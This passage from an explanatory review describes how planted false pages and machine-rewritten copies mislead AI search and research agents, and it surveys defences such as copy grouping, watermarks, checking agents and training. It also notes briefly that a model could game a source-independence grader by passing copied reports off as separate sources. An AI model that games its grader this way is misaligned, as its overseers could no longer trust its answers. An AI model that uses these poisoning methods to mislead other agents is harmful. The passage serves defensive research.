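The researchers then separated the runs by whether the agent had found the true passage. With eight copies in the collection, agents that had found it switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, no more often than with one copy. Agents that had not found it switched 70% to 85% of the time. The copies filled the top results and led agents to stop searching early, so only 20% to 31% of runs reached the true passage, down from 53% to 72% with one copy. Some of the gap in switching rates may arise because agents find the true passage more often on easier questions.

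The effect of extra copies seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that their research agents adopted a false conclusion almost as often with one planted document as with five. The length of the results list may explain the difference. Eight copies can fill a list of three results, while a longer list still has room for other pages.

If copies work mainly by crowding out better pages, an agent that merely discards them is left with nothing useful to read. Yang, Zeng and Li found that neither filtering the retrieved passages nor forcing more searches was enough by itself. They trained agents to look for the original evidence instead. First, the agents learned from examples in which a larger model, with hints about the right articles, searched past the copies. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a right answer backed by the true passage, 0 for declining a question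 that had an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. If an agent's chance of being right is *p*, answering pays more than declining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, an agent should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. Ordinary training sets λ at zero, so guessing is always better than declining to answer. In the researchers' tests on questions with missing evidence, ordinary training cut the share that an agent declined from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

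The training collections sometimes contained copies of the true answer, written in the same style as the copies of the false one, so agents could not learn to distrust all repetition. After training, eight copies of a false answer still changed 29% to 31% of previously right answers. That rate is 30 to 44 points lower than for seven existing search agents, but a determined publisher could still often mislead the trained agent.

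Agents also fail to use agreement among sources when it is plainly available. When a false article misled GPT-5 in Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds, counting the articles on each side would often have exposed it.

### Recognising copies

Before counting how many sources agree, a system can try to group pages that derive from one another. Metales and colleagues first compared articles by the five-word sequences they shared. This method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it missed all 600 articles that three language models had rewritten.

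Their second method looks at what a report adds. Let *E* be the set of names, places, dates, figures and quotations in an article. The novelty of a later report *r* compared with an earlier one *o* is

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

The method treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose an article about Steve Nash mentions five names and dates. If four of them appeared in an earlier article, its novelty is 0.2, and the method groups the two together. If the reporter had instead interviewed a coach and found new figures, three of the five might be new, and the article would count as a separate source.

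This method caught 81% to 91% of the machine rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the rewriting model also invented a few details, the method caught 74%. But it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source such as a press release, because journalists usually add their own material. The method also ignores meaning, so it could mistake a report that a minister denied something for a copy of a report that the minister confirmed it.

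To see whether grouping protects a model, the team inserted true and false claims into real news articles. They showed the model either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest report from each group. The table shows the share of claims that the model accepted.

| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
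| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, rewritten by a model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewritten with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two sources that colluded | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the team found those reprints with the method's own word-matching detector. The rewritten articles are a fairer test, and grouping cut the lies accepted there by about 50 points. Grouping also made Llama 3.2 reject more true claims, because repetition had led it to accept some of those too. Neither model judged the claims well even without grouping, and phi4 rejected half of the true ones when it saw every report.

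Grouping pages does not make it safe to accept a claim automatically once two separate groups support it. If a detector catches each copy with probability 0.92, the chance that at least one of ten copies slips through and looks like a new source is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

In a simulation, a rule requiring agreement among sources accepted 57% of the lies spread by copying, so a deceiver gains by publishing more copies. The rule also rejected every true claim that had only one source. When the team generated 20 networks of ten rewrites each, the novelty method let at least one copy through in 15% of them. The formula predicts 46% because it assumes errors are independent, but the real misses were concentrated in fewer networks.

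### Tracing claims to their origin

Colluding sources defeat every method based on text, because they agree on a lie without copying one another. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at the evidence journalists use, such as agency credits, who owns each outlet, when each article appeared and whether several articles contain the same mistake. They have not tested these signals.

Developers can also train a model to take the independence of its sources into account when it writes an answer. Zhao and colleagues built a small grader that checks, in order, whether the answer cites a relevant page, whether more than one page supports it, whether those pages trace to separate evidence, and how the answer deals with any conflict. The grade runs from 1 to 7 and depends on the first check that the answer fails. The grader matched the reference grade on 83.9% of 1,160 test cases.

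They then used it to reward a model for better answers, while keeping the search results fixed. A separate, larger model judged that 31% of the answers passed the check for independent evidence before training and 62% did afterwards. The reward did not include accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the answers became more correct. The researchers also note that a model could raise its grade by presenting copied reports as separate ones.

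A system that records where each claim came from would not have to judge from the wording whether two sources are independent. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows this idea from scholars of hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad), who examined every person in a report's chain of transmission. In its system for groups of AI agents, a second source strengthens a claim only if the two chains differ in author, model family and original source. The system correctly did not strengthen the claim in any of eight control cases, which included a shared model family and a shared source. The experiments did not cover claims whose support was naturally weak. Most web pages also lack the information such a system would need, since few publishers state which model wrote a page or what text that model drew on.

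## Does it help to filter out machine-written pages or to check claims?

An agent that cannot trace a claim to its origin can still filter out machine-written pages or check claims before relying on them. Filters remove a lot of machine-written text, but much of that text is accurate, and a well-made false page can get through. Checking claims helps more, but even with two kinds of checking in the main experiment on research agents, between 15% and 62% of reports still endorsed a planted false conclusion, depending on the model.

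### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose that 40 of every 100 available pages are synthetic and that a detector misses 30% of them, about the rate that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for Pangram on news and lifestyle sites. The detector removes 28 synthetic pages and leaves 12. If it removes no human page, 72 pages remain and about 17% of them are synthetic. For a miss rate *m* and an original share *p*, the remaining share is

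$$p' = \frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}$$

The same detector helps less on a subject with more synthetic pages. If 80% of the pages are synthetic, 55% of those that pass the filter still are. A detector that misses nearly all synthetic pages, as the free one did on Wix's newest sites, leaves their share almost unchanged.

Asking the agent's own language model to spot machine text is a poor substitute for using a model trained to do it. In *READER* (2026), a small trained model with 1.5 billion parameters beat five general-purpose models by 20–40%.

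Yu and colleagues propose a "perplexity filter" that would screen pages before they enter a search index and flag very fluent text that names few sources. They have not tested it. The filter might remove accurate pages, because the fluent content-farm articles in their experiment were right more often than the pages from Google. False pages could also avoid being flagged by adding made-up citations. The false article about the $8.7 million penalty cited a study that did not exist.

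Other filters look for unnatural wording instead. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) is based on the observation that attackers often produce such wording when they tune a page to match particular queries. Its method hides some of a page's words and tests how easily a language model can restore them. This should catch clumsy attacks, but a false page in ordinary prose would pass.

### Dates, signatures, watermarks and spam rules

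Restricting an agent to pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 removes nearly all machine-written text without a detector. A page's own date is weak evidence, since a publisher can enter any date. The date a web archive copied the page is safer, but the agent should then read the archived copy, because the owner may have later replaced the old text with machine-written text.

How much a date limit harms an agent's answers depends on the question. In tests by Xie and colleagues, models answered almost as many questions correctly with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as with a 2025 one. An agent with this limit could still identify Steve Nash, but it could not recommend this year's running shoes. It would also miss every correction published after the cutoff.

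Signed provenance records let honest publishers identify themselves. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates a file computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It adds a statement of who made the file and with what tools, then signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the file is unchanged and the statement comes from the holder of the key.

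A valid signature on a page's record of origin, as in the C2PA standard, does not show that its contents are true. Content farms can leave the signature out, and its absence means little until most honest pages have one. C2PA was also developed mainly around images, video and audio, where the record can travel inside the file, whereas anyone can copy a web page's words without the record. Signatures could be more useful for recognising copies, since two articles with the same news agency's record share a source.

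A watermark puts the evidence into the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses the preceding text to split its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly favours the green ones. Anyone who knows the rule for the split can count them. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the test score is

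$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

With γ = 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A watermarked text with 140 scores 5.7, which a human text would reach less than once in ten million tries. If another model rewrites half of the text, the count falls to about 120 and the score to 2.8. Roughly one human text in 400 would score that high by chance, so a filter that flagged such scores would discard many human pages. People who run an open model on their own computers can also leave the watermark out. Yu and colleagues add that marking single documents does not address the combined effect of many synthetic pages on rankings.

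Google's spam policy on "scaled content abuse" covers sites that publish many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Axios reports that Google has updated the policy to keep such pages out of its top results. This may help explain why machine-written articles make up a smaller share of Google's results than of new articles, though outsiders cannot separate the policy's effect from that of ordinary ranking. The policy targets bulk publishing, so it suits content farms much better than a single planted page.

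### Is machine authorship the right target?

A detector can judge whether a machine wrote a page without knowing the answer to the question, which is useful on obscure subjects where a fact-checker has little to compare the page with. Filtering out machine-written pages would also address the narrowing of answers that Druck and Smith found, because every self-authored page in their simulations was machine-written. It would remove many of the reworded copies that make one claim look like several, too.

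The filter would have to be almost perfect to stop the narrowing, since a single self-authored page can start it. If ten such pages are online and a detector misses each with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

This assumes independent errors, but the chance is already 51% with two pages. The filter would also remove many ordinary machine-written pages, which had no extra influence on the answers in the simulations.

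Druck and Smith suggest comparing a page with the model's own answer instead of trying to detect machine text, though they consider this harder. The comparison could also catch articles that people write by hand from a chatbot's answer, which a detector would miss, but it might flag a review by a critic who reached the same view independently. They also suggest removing near-duplicates from search results, which helps only where different views exist to replace them.

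Filtering out machine-written pages would also miss many false pages. *DRNoise* used 100 false pages written by hand, so a perfect detector of machine text would have let them all through. Axios reports that companies also pay people to post about their products on Reddit.

In the NAVER experiment with content-farm articles, a perfect filter would have restored the original ten search results. Fewer of the pages would have been correct, and answer accuracy would have barely changed. The agent would have lost some correct restatements but no independent evidence. Machine authorship is therefore a better sign that a page adds nothing new than that it is wrong. This favours limiting how many machine-written pages an agent counts as support over banning it from reading them.

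### Asking the agent to check, or adding a checker

Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of checking on DeerFlow, one of their two open-source research agents. They ran it with three models on 100 report tasks, using the most persuasive kind of false document, a scientific paper from a famous institution.

The first defence is to add a fixed instruction to the user's question, telling the agent to treat what it finds as unverified. The agent may state an important claim as fact only if it has support from a primary source or from reliable sources that don't repeat one another. Otherwise the agent should qualify the claim or leave it out.

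The other defence is an agent that checks the finished report. It picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence on each. It keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that it contradicts, and qualifies or deletes the rest. It runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the report.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range over three models | With Intern-S1-Pro |
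|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% | 57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Every defence helped every model. Combining the two worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but Intern-S1-Pro did slightly worse with both than with either alone. That gap of four or five points on 100 tasks could easily be chance, but for that model, using the checker with the prompt was not visibly better than using the prompt alone.

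A likely reason, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that the checker searches the same polluted pool as the first agent. Honest pages will not mention the invented Gaussian keyword, for example, so a search for its name will mostly bring up the planted papers. If the prompt had led the first agent to hedge the claim, the checker could find those papers, judge the claim supported and remove the hedge.

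The adoption rate also counts only the planted conclusion. A checker that deleted many true but poorly documented claims would score just as well.

Other tests of verification prompts gave mixed results. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two more specific prompts, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. Because these two prompts describe the trap used in the experiment, the paper presents them as a test of the model's ability and not as a practical defence.

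The mathematics in *DRNoise* suggests why such prompts help. Let *r* be the chance that the agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops. Its chance of giving the false answer is then

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

where δ₀ and δ₁ are the chances of giving that answer without and with the contrary evidence. The simple model described earlier, in which an agent needs *m* steps to disprove the answer and may stop with probability *s* before each one, assumed that every search succeeds. If a search advances one step only with probability *p*, and there is no limit on searches,

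$$r = \left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}$$

With invented values of *m* = 5, *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the agent's chance of finding contrary evidence, *r*, is 13%. If a prompt lowers *s* to 0.05, *r* rises to 61%. If the agent always gives the false answer when it finds no contrary evidence, and never when it finds some, the prompt cuts its rate of false answers from 87% to 39%.

Searching more does not help if the agent searches for the wrong thing. In the *EchoSpec* experiments with copied false answers, Yang and colleagues asked agents who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*. The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the copies named his twin, Tim. The search agent Search-R1 read the copies, searched for "Tim Hanseroth", learned that he is a songwriter for the singer, Brandi Carlile, and gave his name. As a check, this second search could only confirm the false answer.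 Yang's team also trained an agent that searched for the performer first and then for the song, whose article names Phil.

### Why a model adopts a page it can recognise as false

The three models that wrote these reports were among the five that had judged every planted document misleading. Of the 6,000 planned documents (60 per task), 5,933 remained after the models' verdicts, revisions and a manual check, so this screening did not select only a few easy cases.

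A model acting as judge only has to decide whether the claim in one document is real, while a model writing a report has to plan, search, summarise and write, and its task doesn't require it to check whether each source's claims are real. The judges probably also searched the ordinary web, where nothing supported the claims, whereas the report writers searched a pool that contained up to three planted documents that agreed with each other.

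The claim can also become separated from its source. WebThinker, the other research agent, condenses what it reads into notes and drafts the report section by section. In the runs the researchers inspected, it recalled false material from early searches and reused it in the final text. By that stage, the agent is working from its notes instead of the doubtful page.

The researchers kept only documents that all five judges rejected, so the judges' success does not show how often they would reject an accurate document. A judge that called every unfamiliar claim misleading would have done equally well.

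*Beyond Belief* (2026) studies the same gap in agents that can act. It records whether a model believes a plausible but false operational notice and whether the model then acts on it in a harmful way. It measures the effect of warnings on both, because a warning could make a model more sceptical in words without changing what it does. It also includes genuine requests, to check whether a defence makes the model refuse legitimate work.

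### Checking evidence as it arrives

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents should check evidence whenever it enters their notes, though they tested only a prompt at the start and a checker at the end. Checking at the end becomes harder as reports grow. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a checker that examines *b* of a report's *n* claims, of which *f* are false. If it picks at random, the chance that it finds no false claim is

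$$q = \prod_{j=0}^{b-1} \frac{n-f-j}{n-j}$$

If a report contains two false claims and a checker examines five claims at random, the chance *q* that it misses both is 55% for a report of 20 claims and 90% for one of 100. To bring *q* below 5%, the checker would have to examine 16 of the 20 claims or 78 of the 100. A checker that can recognise the important claims needs to examine fewer, which is why Zhu and colleagues' checker starts by picking them out.

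A reader should accept a report that passes its checks only if the chance that it is reliable is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of a reliable report and *L* is the loss from an unreliable one. If the loss is nine times the value, the reader should be at least 90% sure. Passing five checks may be enough to accept a short report but not a long one.

Checking each page when the agent opens it could take fewer tokens than checking the finished report, because agents open few pages. Suppose that one check makes a search, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100, which counts as 1,100 tokens at the weights that Xie and colleagues used. The median agent in He's recorded runs opened eight pages, so checking each once would take 8,800 tokens, compared with 110,000 for a hundred claims in a finished report. The size of a check is invented, and the saving shrinks if each page contributes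 several claims. The agent would also have to ignore the snippets of pages it had not opened, since a planted snippet can contain the false conclusion by itself.

Existing systems that check claims on entry mostly test whether a claim matches its source. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an agent submits each claim with the exact location of its evidence, and a verifier fetches the content at that location. The verifier checks exact values mechanically, for example whether a user's stored savings goal is $20,000. A separate model judges claims that need interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the cited content. If the verifier cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and tells the agent why.

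This would stop an agent from inventing a figure or misquoting a page, but not from repeating the $8.7 million penalty, because the false article does give that figure. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which screens the facts that an agent saves to its long-term memory, has the same limit because it counts a fact as contaminated if it is wrong according to its source. It also measures how many correct facts the screen admits, because a screen that rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

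Checking whether the source itself is right still requires the methods from the two previous sections. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested such rules on groups of agents that share a memory, with the origin of every source known in advance. Rules based on agreement between sources, consistency and source authority each let some false claims into the memory and then into answers. Whether a claim got in depended more on the form of its second source than on whether it was true, even when the system had a perfect record of who had copied whom.

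### Training on misleading results

Training, which changes what an agent looks for, produced the largest gains in Yang and colleagues' *EchoSpec* experiments. The table compares defences for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The middle columns show how often false copies changed answers that the agent had got right without them.

| Defence | Answers changed by one copy | Answers changed by eight copies | Correct with eight copies |
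|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Prompt warning of unreliable pages | 42.1% | 61.0% | 4.7% |
| Verification prompt and at least three searches | 26.7% | 54.1% | 7.8% |
| Filter that removes clusters of similar passages | 35.4% | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| Training on false copies | 14.3% | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| Training and the filter | 13.8% | 12.8% | 19.0% |

The questions are hard for a model of this size, and even the trained agent answered only 27% correctly with no copies present. The filter prevented many wrong answers, but it cannot separate false copies from true ones. On one of the two test sets, when all eight copies gave the right answer, the filter cut the untrained model's accuracy from 52% to 25%.

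Both stages of the training mattered. With eight copies, worked examples from a larger model lowered the rate from 58.8% to 47.2%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it further, to 28.9%. Reinforcement learning without the examples left the rate at 69.4%, worse than no training. Because the larger model relied on hints about the right articles, the method needs questions whose evidence someone has already located. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the agent resisted copies equally well but declined only 21% of questions whose evidence was missing, instead of 38%.

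The extra computation was modest. One training run took about two hours on four data-centre graphics processors. With eight copies in the collection, the trained agent made 2.81 searches per question and Search-R1 made 1.94, compared with 2.71 and 2.52 without copies. On seven ordinary test sets, the trained agent declined more questions than Search-R1, so it answered fewer correctly (34.9% against 38.4%). It was right on 47.1% of the questions it did answer.

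Training protected the agent less against copies from a model that had not written the training copies. Eight copies changed 19.0% of the agent's answers when they came from the model used in training, but 38.8% when they came from another company's model. The two sets were about equally difficult for the untrained agent, so the gap probably comes from the training.

The training also taught the agent to trust the original source. In some exercises, the researchers edited the Wikipedia passage itself and rewarded the agent for reporting the edited answer. This training makes sense for articles that have been updated, but it would leave the agent vulnerable to anyone who altered a respected page.

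*MetaResearcher* (2026) trains research agents on a wider range of misleading material in a simulated web. Some articles imitate prestigious journals, and some groups of credible-looking sources contradict one another, so an agent cannot settle the question by counting citations. In the hardest cases, some paragraphs of an otherwise accurate article are false. The agent then cannot simply accept or reject the whole page, and a filter by publisher, date or authorship would treat the true and false paragraphs alike.
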